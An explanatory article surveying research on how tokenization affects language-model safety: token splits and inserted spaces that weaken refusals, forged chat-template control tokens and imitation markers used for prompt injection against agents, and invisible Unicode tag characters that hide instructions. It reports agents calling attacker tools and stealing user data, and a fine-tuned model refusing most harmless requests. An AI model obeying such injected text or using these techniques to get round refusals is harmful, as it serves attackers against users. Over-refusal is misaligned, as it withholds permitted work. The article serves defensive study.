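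Some splits even improved performance. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so it splits 1000000 into 100 · 000 · 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right instead, as in 1,000,000, the model's accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Single-character tokens raised its accuracy at describing code from 68.6% to 82.9%.

The models seem to treat unusual splits as misspellings. Zheng and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 to repeat words given in non-canonical tokens, and it succeeded about 91% of the time before instruction tuning and 92% after. Both versions performed close to chance at telling a misspelled word from a correctly spelled word split in an unusual way.

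Models without instruction tuning imitated the apparent misspellings and produced nonsense. Tuned models replied fluently, apparently because they had learned to treat the user's message and their own answer as separate turns. To test this explanation, Zheng and colleagues tuned a small Llama model with and without a chat template, then gave it prompts split into single-character tokens. With the template, 79% of the words in its answers were on a list of common English words, compared with 7% without it.

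### Refusals can fail while understanding survives

Geh and colleagues studied whether a model still refuses a harmful request when the same text is split into different tokens. They first confirmed that models retain the meaning of text split in different ways, using 15 multiple-choice questions and small versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. Accuracy declined gradually as the splits moved away from the canonical one. They then searched for splits of harmful requests that made the models more likely to comply. An automatic scorer rated the answers from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to relevant answers that did not refuse.

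On AdvBench, one of three sets of harmful requests, the average score with canonical tokens was about 0.02 for each model. With the altered splits, it rose to 0.28 for Llama 3, 0.21 for OLMo 2 and 0.15 for Gemma 2. Scores rose on the other two sets too, though in one case by only 0.06. The averages stayed well below 1, so the altered splits weakened refusals but did not remove them.

Geh and colleagues attribute the difference to how developers train models. Pre-training uses enormous amounts of text in which related words often have unrelated tokens. Zheng and colleagues give the example of GPT-2's tokenizer, which keeps "dictionary" whole but splits "dictionaries" into "diction" and "aries". A model can connect the two more easily if it learns how its tokens are spelled, and that knowledge also helps with splits it has never seen. Safety training comes later and uses far less data, all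 of it in canonical tokens, so refusals may depend more on familiar tokens. Geh and colleagues suggest that a full solution might require safety training during pre-training.

The amount of data cannot be the whole explanation. Instruction tuning is also a late and fairly small stage that uses canonical tokens, yet Zheng and colleagues found that it lets models answer unusual splits fluently. The findings may fit together because the models could already recognise the words, and instruction tuning only had to teach them to answer in normal text. To refuse a harmful request in unusual tokens, however, a model must connect what looks like a badly misspelled request with a refusal, and its training may never have included such a pair.

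### Misspelled requests and safety training

Li, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, scanned 30,000 examples from three public safety-training datasets for prompts in which someone had deliberately broken up or disguised words, and found none. On test prompts, their scanner caught at least 99% of the heavily altered ones but only 30% of the ones with the fewest inserted spaces, so it may have missed light alterations in the datasets. The companies that made the tested models don't publish their own training data, which could differ from these datasets.

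Li and colleagues also tested how altered spelling and spacing affect refusals. Unlike in the experiments by Geh and colleagues, the text itself changes. The tokenizer still splits the altered text in the canonical way, but important words no longer match their usual tokens.

They measured the effect at the first token of the answer. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and its answer often starts differently depending on whether it will refuse ("Sorry") or comply ("Sure"). With R as a set of typical refusal tokens and A as a set of typical compliance tokens, they define

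gap = max logit in R − max logit in A

A positive gap means the model leans towards refusal. Before safety training, three models had average gaps of only 1.6 to 2.6 on harmful requests. The finished versions had gaps of 9.0 to 15.7, so later training created most of the gap.

Li and colleagues then inserted spaces chosen to lower the gap. In models from five families, this made the gap negative for 80% to 100% of the requests that the models would have refused. Another AI model judged 167 of the resulting answers and found 18% harmful and a further 30% partly harmful. It found the rest harmless, even though the first token no longer pointed to a refusal.

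To find where the signal arises, they estimated how much each of the models' layers (stages of computation between input and output) added to the gap. They found that the refusal signal came mainly from roughly the last 30% of layers. They also used activation patching, which copies a layer's internal values from a run on the normal prompt into a run on the altered one, to see how much of the gap returns.

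Li and colleagues say that patching also shows the disruption is in the late layers, but their results are less clear. The layer that closed most of the gap was layer 19 of 36 in Qwen-3-4B, 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 and 9 of 32 in Mistral. It was in the last 30% of layers only in Gemma. The estimates are also rough, because they use only 20 prompts per model. The results are consistent with unfamiliar tokens disturbing earlier processing, so that the late layers, which normally turn the results of that processing into a refusal, receive a weaker signal.

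If missing examples caused the weakness, adding them to the training data should repair it. Li and colleagues tried 68 combinations of model, training method and data. The training methods were supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to prefer the better of two answers. Many combinations included altered harmful requests paired with refusals.

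No DPO setting gave a reliable improvement. The best result was for Mistral, where the attack success rate fell from 35% without extra training to an average of 26% over four runs that differed only in random seed. The rate varied by 17 percentage points between runs, and one run ended at 37%.

Supervised fine-tuning sometimes lowered the attack success rate much further, but the models also refused more harmless requests. Gemma's attack success rate fell from 14% to 1.5%, while its refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 6% to 67%. One setting for Llama 3.1 lowered the attack success rate from 37% to 29.5% without this side effect, but Li and colleagues consider differences under ten percentage points to be within the range of disagreement between their AI judges.

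The added examples therefore did not teach these models to tell harmful altered requests from harmless ones. Training might still fix the problem, because Li and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added parameters and mostly used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. A separate safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, did better in the same tests, lowering the attack success rate to 10% for Llama 3.1 and 7% for Mistral while refusals of harmless requests rose by less than one percentage point.

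### Who can choose the tokens?

An attacker must be able to send token ids to choose how an unchanged text is split. Many commercial services accept only text and tokenize it themselves, so every user gets the canonical split. Geh and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents their attack. Their search also needed the model's token probabilities, which many companies don't reveal.

People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can give it any token ids they like, but they can also retrain it to remove its refusals, so non-canonical tokens add little to what they can already do. The risk is greater for a service that accepts ids from strangers, for instance because some customers need that option for fine-tuning.

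Such a service can restore the canonical split by decoding the ids and tokenizing the text again. This can also change legitimate input, because some vocabularies have several ids for one string. Gemma 2, for example, has two ids for the letter "q". Geh and colleagues count 8,381 conflicting pairs of ids in its vocabulary, 121,995 in OLMo 2's and 309,862 in Llama 3's. Many of these pairs may come from incomplete tokens, since a decoder turns different fragments of characters into the same replacement character.

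Accepting only text does not prevent attacks that alter spelling, because anyone who can type a message can misspell a word. A filter and the model behind it may also split the same text differently. *TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025) found that a small change can therefore make the filter misclassify a message that the model still understands.

### When a model's own output comes back as different tokens

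Models sometimes generate non-canonical tokens without any attacker. A model usually picks each token at random from its computed probabilities, so it can pick "T" and then "he". If the software passes on only the text, the next program reads "The" as a single token. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes this mismatch in the training of AI agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. *T1* (2026), a paper on training agents to use a computer terminal, defines the problem as a failure to get the same tokens back after decoding and encoding. Phan and colleagues use the same test for invalid sequences.

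The effect on an ordinary conversation is probably small. When the application sends the model its earlier answers as text, the tokenizer converts them to canonical tokens, the form most common in the model's training data. Training is more sensitive to the difference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and the trainer makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely. A trainer that receives only text may adjust the probability of tokens the model never generated.

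*Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens in agents. The model generates "having" as h · aving. The agent's software stores the text and includes it in the next request, where the tokenizer may split it into hav · ing. If it does, the training system can't match the start of the second request with the end of the first, even though the text is identical.

Other steps in an agent's software can change the text itself. He et al. found that Qwen's chat template can remove an earlier reasoning marker when it reformats the conversation. Software that handles tool calls may also repair or reformat them before storing them.

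A mismatch can also change how strongly training rewards or penalises an attempt. If the system can't join two requests from the same attempt, it may store them as separate training examples. Suppose one attempt succeeds with a score of 1 and another fails with a score of 0. The average is 0.5, and a common method rewards or penalises each attempt by its distance from that average. If the successful attempt is split into three examples, each with a score of 1, the average over examples becomes 0.75. Each successful example is then only 0.25 above the average, while the failure is 0.75 below it.

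Some training frameworks average over examples in this way, while others average over whole attempts, which He and colleagues recommend. When they trained a coding agent, only 36% of attempts produced a single example, and the average was 2.4. Token mismatches were only one cause of the splits, since the agent's software can also split an attempt by summarising earlier text or starting additional agents.

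Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how often the tokens change when the text stays the same. They generated 2,048 answers for each of 12 combinations of model and task, decoded them and tokenized the text again, leaving out a few special cases such as answers that spelled out a control token in ordinary tokens. The tokens changed most often for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, on school-level maths problems, in 4.1% of answers without a chat template and 5.2% with one. No other combination exceeded 0.4%.

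Most tokens stayed the same even in answers that changed, so the affected tokens never exceeded 0.08% of the total. Of the 274 places where the tokens differed, the tokenizer merged several tokens into fewer in 201, moved a boundary in 65, and split tokens further in 8.

These figures also suggest that a customer who checks a per-token bill by tokenizing the answer again may count slightly fewer tokens than the model generated. If the difference is larger, the customer can't tell from the text alone whether the model split the answer unusually or the service inflated the bill, because the text is the same either way.

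To measure how much the mismatch matters in training, Dong and Qin split some tokens and compared how far this shifted the model's update with how far an entirely different batch of examples shifted it. Splitting about one token in 25 shifted the update 0.556 times as far as changing the batch did. That is a large effect for such a small edit, but even the smallest share of tokens they tested was more than 30 times the highest rate in their survey of real output.

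The effect on the finished model is less certain. Dong and Qin trained 18 pairs of models on maths problems, using the original tokens for one model in each pair and splitting a tenth of the tokens for the other. The model with the original tokens scored higher in 14 pairs. Its average advantage was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so the true average could be zero. Scores also varied widely by chance, often differing by about ten points between models trained on the same data in a different order.

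Training systems can avoid the problem by keeping the original token ids. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* states the rule as "never re-encode tokens you've decoded". *ProRL Agent* (2026) follows the same principle and tokenizes only new messages, such as tool results. Keeping the ids can be difficult with an outside service, which may return only text or a formatted tool call (*Polar*, 2026). vLLM's OpenAI-compatible server used to return only text, but it can now return the exact ids on request.

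Restoring the original ids afterwards can introduce a different error. He et al. describe two frameworks that save the ids of each answer and put them back into the next request before training. But if the model generated h · aving and received it as hav · ing in the next request, its next answer depended on hav · ing. Training with the restored ids then pairs that answer with a prompt the model never received.

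## Can text from outside turn into a control token?

Attackers who can send only text may be able to produce a control token by typing its name, even though they usually can't choose how the tokenizer splits their text. Developers of open-weight models publish these names. If a web page contains one, the tokenizer may convert it into the same reserved id that the chat template uses to mark where a message starts or ends. The model may then process the rest of the page as a new message, perhaps one from the user.

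The risk is greatest for agents, which read web pages, emails and files through tools and may also be able to send messages or money. An attacker can hide instructions in material that an agent will read, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection.

### One string, two encodings

Qwen3's tokenizer can encode the twelve-character marker that opens a turn as one reserved id or as six ordinary tokens. Both decode to the same bytes (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026, *Same Bytes, Different Authority*), so the request and the server's log look identical either way.

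The server software determines whether a control token's name in outside text reaches the model as a control token or as ordinary text. Common tokenizers match the names of control tokens first and apply merges only to the remaining text. The same function often tokenizes both the template, which has to produce control tokens, and the messages, which shouldn't. Zhan and colleagues put six markers into user messages and tool results on a server running vLLM 0.11.0, and all six reached the model as reserved ids.

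Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, state the condition for preventing this. Let E(t) be the ids that the tokenizer produces from a text t, and let C be the control ids that the template uses. Outsiders can't forge a marker if

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t

They tested 256 popular chat tokenizers, and under default settings every one violated the condition.

### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

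A forged marker can end a tool result early, much as a quotation mark in a customer's name can end the name early in SQL injection. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison, and *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) compares inserting raw text into a prompt to pasting it into an SQL command.

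The remedy works better for databases than for language models. A database follows a fixed grammar, so it can't run a customer's name as a command if the application escapes the name correctly or sends it separately. A language model has no such grammar. Training makes it likely to treat control tokens as boundaries, but it may also treat ordinary text that resembles a boundary as one. Encoding a forged marker as ordinary tokens therefore keeps the control token's id out of the input, but doesn't guarantee that the model will treat the marker as ordinary text.

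### What forged markers add to an attack

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) compares injected instructions in plain text with instructions wrapped in the target model's chat template, using two benchmarks. InjecAgent checks whether an agent calls the attacker's tool after reading one poisoned tool result, and AgentDojo runs complete multi-step tasks. Across six open models, the template raised the average attack success rate from 15.13% to 45.90% on InjecAgent and from 5.18% to 32.05% on AgentDojo.

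Templates from open models also worked against some closed models whose templates are secret. On AgentDojo, the template from OpenAI's open model GPT-oss raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%.

These results don't show whether the models responded to the reserved ids or to the look of the template, because the wrapper added both. Chang and colleagues also rewrote the template in look-alike characters, which lowered the success rate on Qwen3 from 54.8% to 17.5%. But as Zhan and colleagues note, this changed the text as well as the ids.

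### Separating the id from the text

To separate the two, Zhan and colleagues kept the text the same and changed only its encoding. Their attacker controls the text of one tool result and nothing else, and succeeds if the agent calls a tool that the attacker named. The experiment compares four conditions:

| Condition | Forged markers | Rest of the tool result |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | reserved ids | usual tokens |
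| Split | ordinary tokens | usual tokens |
| Matched | reserved ids | some words split further, to match Split's token count |
| Plaintext | none, only role names in plain words | usual tokens |

The tool result decodes to identical text under Reserved, Split and Matched. Splitting the markers also adds 7 to 33 tokens, and unusual or longer sequences can change a model's behaviour by themselves. A direct comparison of Reserved with Split would mix that effect with the loss of the reserved ids. Matched has as many tokens as Split but keeps the ids, so Zhan and colleagues define the gap as

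Δ = ASR(Matched) − ASR(Split)

where ASR is the attack success rate. The control is cautious, because any harm that the oddly split words do to the attack lowers the rate under Matched and makes the gap smaller.

They used one fixed forged system message for each of four model families, with 400 InjecAgent cases for each of two attack types. In "direct harm" the injected instruction calls a harmful tool, and in "data stealing" it sends the user's data to the attacker. They ran every test three to five times and accepted a gap only if it was statistically significant in every run. The table gives success rates in per cent and gaps in percentage points:

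| Model | Attack | Plaintext | Split | Matched | Reserved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | direct harm | 20.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | data stealing | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | direct harm | 51.6 | 39.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | data stealing | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | direct harm | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 60.0 |
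| GLM-4.5 | data stealing | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | direct harm | 31.1 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | data stealing | 57.8 | 39.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 39.3 |

Matched stays within 1.7 points of Reserved throughout, so the extra tokens have little effect. On Llama, GLM and Seed-OSS, the attacker scores 39 to 66 points lower without the reserved ids. On Llama and Seed-OSS, the attacker also scores lower with the split markers than with plain role names.

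Qwen3-8B is the exception, with a gap of 8 points for direct harm and no significant gap for data stealing. The split markers still do far better than plain text. This model is very sensitive to how the markers are spelled. Capitalising the first letter of each split marker lowered its direct-harm rate by a further 39 points, but changed the rate by less than 10 points on every other model.

Qwen3-8B normally writes out its reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues suppressed this reasoning, success fell from 75.3% to 35.8% under Split but rose slightly in the conditions with reserved ids. The gap for direct harm grew to 50 points. This suggests that Qwen3-8B can infer a new turn from the text if it can reason first, but doesn't need to infer one when it receives a reserved id.

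The result for Qwen3-8B also depends on the wording of the attack. With two other forged messages, the gaps were 18.8 and −0.3 points. The second message succeeded about 94% of the time under every condition, which left little room for the ids to make a difference. On Llama, the same two messages gave gaps of 61.5 and 54.6 points.

### Which part of the input carries the signal?

Zhan and colleagues tested whether the forged marker's power comes from its input vector by replacing that vector and leaving everything else in place. They ran all 510 direct-harm cases on two models:

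| Vector at the marker's position | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's own | 84.1% | 98.2% |
| Another control token's | 86.9% | 96.1% |
| The nearest ordinary token's | 78.2% | 98.4% |
| Average of the split marker's tokens | 76.9% | 58.4% |
| None replaced, marker split as usual | 78.2% | 39.8% |

Another control token's vector works about as well as the original on both models, so the attack doesn't depend on one particular id. On Llama, the vector of the nearest ordinary token works too, although that token has nothing to do with message boundaries. Averaging the vectors of the marker's ordinary tokens recovers only part of the effect. The differences on Qwen3-8B are too small to conclude much from.

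The preference for reserved markers seems to come from instruction tuning. Zhan and colleagues compared three models with their versions from before tuning. They measured how much the reserved ids raised the logit of the attacker's tool relative to the user's tool:

| Model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.15 | 7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | 0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | 0.33 |

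A plausible reason is that markers appear only at real message boundaries during this training, so the model learns to treat them as the start of a new message.

### Complete agent tasks

A call to the wrong tool doesn't always achieve the attacker's aim. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if the agent has completed the attacker's task by the end. On 409 pairs of user and attacker tasks, Zhan and colleagues found gaps of 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 points for Qwen3-32B. On a further 224 pairs, they tested these two models and Seed-OSS on three groups of tasks, and Llama on one. The gap was positive in all ten combinations of model and task group, and in six of them it was significant in every run.

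The gaps are smaller than on InjecAgent partly because the attacks succeed less often to begin with. In Llama's banking tasks, encoding the markers as ordinary text lowered the attack success rate from 22.5% to 6.7%, a reduction of about 70%. The agent still completed the user's own task about as often, in 24.0% of cases compared with 26.6% before.

### The standard option misses tool markers

Hugging Face's tokenizers have an option that encodes control tokens in a text as ordinary tokens, as in the Split condition. It affects only the tokens that a model's configuration declares "special". Many configurations don't declare the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning as special, so the option leaves those markers as single ids and gives no warning.

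Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most-downloaded chat models that met their technical requirements, and grouped the tokenizers that behaved identically into 67 configurations. In 33 of these, covering 255 models, the option left intact at least one tool or reasoning marker that an outsider could insert, with a median of four. The affected models included Qwen3, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Llama 3.1 or GPT-oss.

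Yang and colleagues got a similar result in an audit of 256 tokenizers. With the option switched on, 56.6% still allowed a forged control token. The share was 84.7% for Qwen's tokenizers, 72.2% for DeepSeek's, and zero for Meta's, Google's and OpenAI's.

The markers that the option misses help attackers. When Zhan and colleagues built the forged message from these markers alone, the reserved ids raised the attack's success rate by 9.4 to 19.9 points on the four models that have them. The success rate was still 18 to 51 points lower than with a forged system message.

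Both teams propose encoding outside text with a copy of the tokenizer that doesn't recognise the names of control tokens. The application must track which parts of the prompt came from outside and encode them separately. If it joins everything into one string first, the ordinary tokenizer will still convert markers in the outside text into control tokens. The version by Zhan and colleagues did not change how 562 harmless tool results were tokenized. Some tokenizers need an extra step because their ordinary vocabulary includes control ids, which merges can produce.

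Yang and colleagues tested 16,415 altered marker names. Without any defence, 27.3% produced a reserved id, compared with 5.1% with the standard option and none with their separate encoder. The encoder makes the ids safe, but attackers can still look for ordinary text that has a similar effect. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, attackers who searched for such text came within 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points of their success rate without the defence.

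### An earlier test found no effect

Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, automated the search for effective forged templates. Their attack succeeded an average of 79.76% of the time on AgentDojo across seven closed models. They also assessed 942 commercial agents and reported over 70 vulnerabilities, all of which the vendors confirmed.

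In a test of the role of reserved ids on Qwen3-8B, Zhan and colleagues reported that splitting the markers into single characters lowered the probability of the attacker's tool call only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Deng and colleagues concluded that the attack relies on text that looks like tags and doesn't need control tokens.

Zhan and colleagues repeated the measurement on their own cases by making each model begin a tool call and recording how much probability it gave to the attacker's tool. Splitting lowered that probability only from 99.998% to 99.860% on Qwen3-8B, close to the earlier result, but from 95.5% to 55.7% on Llama. When they let Qwen3-8B generate complete responses, the same splitting lowered the attacker's success rate by 54 points.

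The probability on Qwen3-8B started so close to 100% that a difference would hardly show. The repeated measurement also required a tool call, so it couldn't detect cases in which the model would have called no tool. The null result therefore doesn't show that reserved ids have no effect. However, the 54 points aren't a good estimate of what a deployer would gain, because the standard option splits markers into longer pieces, and the gap for that split on Qwen3-8B was only 8 points.

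### Imitation markers on commercial models

Edelman and colleagues asked whether imitation markers work when the model receives them as ordinary text. They tested commercial models on AgentDojo's "workspace" tasks, using more than 100 random pairs of user and attacker tasks for each model. The injected text imitated the end of the tool result and a new user request.

A model may refuse a harmful task no matter who asks, and such a refusal doesn't show that it recognised the forgery. In a control test, the real user therefore made the attacker's request after the first task was finished. Dividing the injection rate by the control rate shows how often the model obeyed the imitation compared with the real user:

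| Model | Injected text asks | Real user asks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 46.9% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 49.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7% | 66.6% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2% | 65.5% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0% | 34.8% | 63.1% |

Claude Opus 5 probably didn't trust the injected text more than the user, because the margin of error for its ratio includes 100%. The ratio also doesn't measure overall risk. GPT-5.4 and Opus 5 both have ratios near 100%, but GPT-5.4 carried out the injected task in 47.8% of cases and Opus 5 in 29.7%.

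The threat model is permissive, because the attacker could insert any text into the tool result and the software didn't escape any characters. AgentDojo normally passes tool results through YAML, a format for structured data that escapes some characters. Under that default, the attack had a ratio of 86.6% for GPT-5.4 but failed against Opus 5. Opus 5's resistance depended on the format, however. When Edelman and colleagues used JSON instead, and escaped quotation marks and line breaks, the ratio was 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5.

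They also built a simpler test in which users and attackers ask for the same kinds of everyday tasks, such as adding a meeting to a calendar. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%).

### Do the results conflict?

The three studies answer different questions:

| Study | Held constant | Varied | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | text | token ids | whether the agent calls the attacker's tool |
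| Deng and colleagues | text | token ids | probability of the attacker's tool call on Qwen3-8B |
| Edelman and colleagues | markers sent as ordinary text | whether the user or the injected text asks | whether the agent completes the task |

Zhan and colleagues can measure how much reserved ids add, but only on models they run themselves. Edelman and colleagues show that imitation is enough to deceive commercial models, but they didn't test real control tokens, so they can't measure how much those would add. Their finding also depends on the companies' servers encoding the markers as ordinary text, which outsiders can't verify.

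These findings are compatible, because reserved ids can make an attack much stronger even if a good imitation also works. Attacks with split markers still succeeded in 11% to 90% of cases in the InjecAgent experiment. Edelman and colleagues combined imitation markers with text that sounded like a user. They also tuned their attack more than the InjecAgent experiment did, which used fixed messages.

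The two audits show that special tokens can appear inside a message with popular open-weight tokenizers under default settings, although Edelman and colleagues write that this can never happen in modern chat templates.

Yang and colleagues measured both effects on the same five open models. The models had to classify or answer questions about a text that contained an injected instruction. When the system message gave only the task, the instruction succeeded 62.4% of the time without markers, 92.8% with imitation markers around it and 99.9% with real control tokens. The look of the markers therefore added about 30 percentage points, and the real token ids added only about 7 more.

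The ids mattered much more on some models when the system message also told the model to treat the user's text as data:

| Model | No markers | Markers as ordinary text | Markers as control tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0% | 23.3% | 99.0% |

Real control tokens add little to an attack if the model readily obeys any injected instruction, but they can add a lot if the model has been told to ignore such instructions. That warning stopped nearly every attack on Gemma-4-31B and none on GPT-oss-20B, so how much the tokens add also varies between models.

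Removing the control-token ids can help the attacker. Without the warning, forged system messages succeeded 46.9% of the time as control tokens and 68.0% as ordinary text. Yang and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the forged text remaining inside the user's turn, which the model is about to answer.

### Why models fall for imitations

A model could identify the sender of every message by looking only at the real control tokens. Edelman and colleagues show that two layers are enough for a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to do this. But a model can also guess the sender from a message's style or from any text that looks like a marker. All three methods give the same answer on ordinary training data, so training does not favor the safe method of relying only on real control tokens.

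Training against one kind of deception may not help with another. Edelman and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-27B who had sent particular passages, and it answered incorrectly every time when either the content or imitation markers were misleading. They trained one copy on misleading content and another on imitation markers, then tested both on unfamiliar examples:

| Accuracy on | Trained on misleading content | Trained on imitation markers |
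|---|---|---|
| Misleading content | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 100% |
| Other imitation markers | 36.2% | 100% |

Developers who train only against instructions in plain language may therefore leave a model open to imitation markers.

### Escaping in templates

An application can alter forged markers before they reach the tokenizer. Rashidi studied Handlebars, a template language that Microsoft's Semantic Kernel supports for prompts. Handlebars inserts text unchanged where the template uses triple braces, but replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML where it uses double braces. This replacement breaks markers that contain angle brackets but leaves square brackets, colons and hash signs unchanged.

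He tested six styles of marker, and injected instructions without markers, on four models. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini abandoned its task:

| Marker style | Marker types that escaping changes | Unescaped | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | all | 56% | 12% |
| XML tags | all | 94% | 75% |
| ChatML, an early OpenAI format | all | 15% | 10% |
| Llama 2 | two-thirds | 33% | 0% |
| Role names with colons | none | 100% | 100% |
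| Markdown headings | none | 88% | 88% |
| No markers | – | 88% | 90% |

Each rate comes from 16 scenarios run three times, so small differences mean little. Escaping had the largest effect where it altered the markers and no effect where it left them unchanged. The choice of model mattered more than escaping. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every attack with or without escaping, while GPT-4.1 mini abandoned its task in 96% of unescaped trials and 94% of escaped trials.

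Rashidi sent each prompt as a single user message through a commercial service, so the markers reached the models as ordinary text. He expects escaping to help more on local servers that convert marker names into control tokens, because it would also prevent that conversion.

Altering the markers also alters legitimate text, such as a programmer's request to explain a chat template. Yang and colleagues gave models 200 tasks that involved copying, counting or removing the names of their own control tokens. Accuracy was 2.2% when the software deleted the names first, 23.0% when it replaced them with a placeholder and 24.1% when it substituted look-alike characters. With no defence it was 8.5%, partly because a model that copies such a name may end its own turn. Their separate encoder, which keeps every character, reached 59.9%.

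### Role embeddings

Escaping changes the text, but software can also label each token's source directly. Role embeddings add a vector for the sender's role to every token's input vector, much as GPT-2 adds one for position. An attacker can imitate the user's markers and style in an email, but when a tool retrieves that email, each of its tokens still gets the vector for tool output. The model needs additional training to learn to rely on these vectors.

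Edelman and colleagues cite two proposals of this kind. They also cite related designs that leave gaps between the position numbers of different messages or process each role in a separate stream. These designs improved resistance to prompt injection, but their developers didn't test them against forged control tokens.

Yang and colleagues tested two published designs that separate instructions from data in the input vectors. In the models trained this way, the training gave most of the protection and a safer tokenizer added no further protection, but accuracy on harmless input was 11.4 points lower. Without such training, the safer tokenizer lowered the success rate of forged system messages from 98.0% to 66.6%.

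### Role probes

Another approach is to detect when the model misidentifies who sent a message. The server knows where each message came from, so it only needs to find out which sender the model attributes it to. Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model whether the user had sent a particular passage. This worked until the injected text included an instruction to say that everything came from a tool.

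They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the model's internal values. For each token, the probe estimates whether the model is treating it as tool output. If any token in a tool result seems to come from another source, the system flags the whole result. They trained the probes on conversations filled with random tokens, with no examples of attacks. This worked better than training on realistic attacks, perhaps because random text contains no stylistic hints.

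Edelman and colleagues compared both methods on 1,000 conversations per condition. The table shows how many tool results each method flagged:

| Tool result | Gemma 4 31B, asked | Gemma 4 31B, probe | Qwen3.5-27B, asked | Qwen3.5-27B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Injection | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Injection that tells the model to lie about the source | 0% | 100% | 25% | 100% |

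The 95% confidence intervals allow for up to 0.4% false alarms and 0.4% missed attacks. In a broader test, including AgentDojo and other unfamiliar data, the probes caught more than 99% of the attacks without a false alarm. That test had only 2,156 harmless samples, so the actual rate of false alarms could still be about one in 700. An agent that reads thousands of tool results a day could therefore raise several false alarms.

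The broader test counted only attacks that had fooled the model at least once in eight attempts. That is reasonable for a detector of successful deception, but the 99% doesn't apply to every attempted attack. Edelman and colleagues also didn't test attackers who design their text to fool the probe. A probe needs access to the model's internal values, so customers of a closed service can't add one themselves. A probe also can't detect injected instructions that the model correctly recognises as tool output but follows anyway.

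## What happens when a person and a model see different text?

Attackers can inject instructions into a text more easily when the people who handle it can't see them. Software displays text by looking up a shape for each code point in a font and drawing it. A model that reads text receives token ids, not the drawing. Some code points have no shape, some letters look the same as others, and a web page can supply a font that draws any character as any other. Someone who checks a text on the screen may therefore approve something different from what the model reads.

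### Characters without a visible form

The Unicode tag block, U+E0000 to U+E007F, contains an invisible counterpart for every printable ASCII character. The counterpart of "A", U+0041, is U+E0041. As Microsoft (2026) explains in a report on phishing emails that misused these characters, Unicode originally meant them to mark the language of a text and has since deprecated most of the block. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales still need it. The flag of Wales consists of seven code points:

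| Code point | Meaning | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|
| U+1F3F4 | black flag | F0 9F 8F B4 |
| U+E0067 | tag g | F3 A0 81 A7 |
| U+E0062 | tag b | F3 A0 81 A2 |
| U+E0077 | tag w | F3 A0 81 B7 |
| U+E006C | tag l | F3 A0 81 AC |
| U+E0073 | tag s | F3 A0 81 B3 |
| U+E007F | end of the tags | F3 A0 81 BF |

Software that supports the sequence draws a single Welsh flag. Other software should draw only a black flag, because under Unicode's emoji standard, quoted in Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, programs without tag support should show tag characters "as invisible". The same rule also hides a whole sentence written in tag letters.

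Zero-width characters are also invisible on their own, but software that deletes all of them damages legitimate text. The zero-width space (U+200B) marks a place where a line may break. The zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) keeps neighbouring letters from connecting, which Persian spelling often requires. *H-Net++* (2025), a byte-level model design, gives this character an extra input vector so that the model can learn how Persian uses it. The zero-width joiner (U+200D) combines several emoji into one and is also used in Indic scripts.

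A variation selector follows another character and specifies which version of it to display, such as a colour emoji instead of a plain black symbol. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* reports that variation selectors can also carry hidden data, and describes a way to encode any data using only two different invisible characters.

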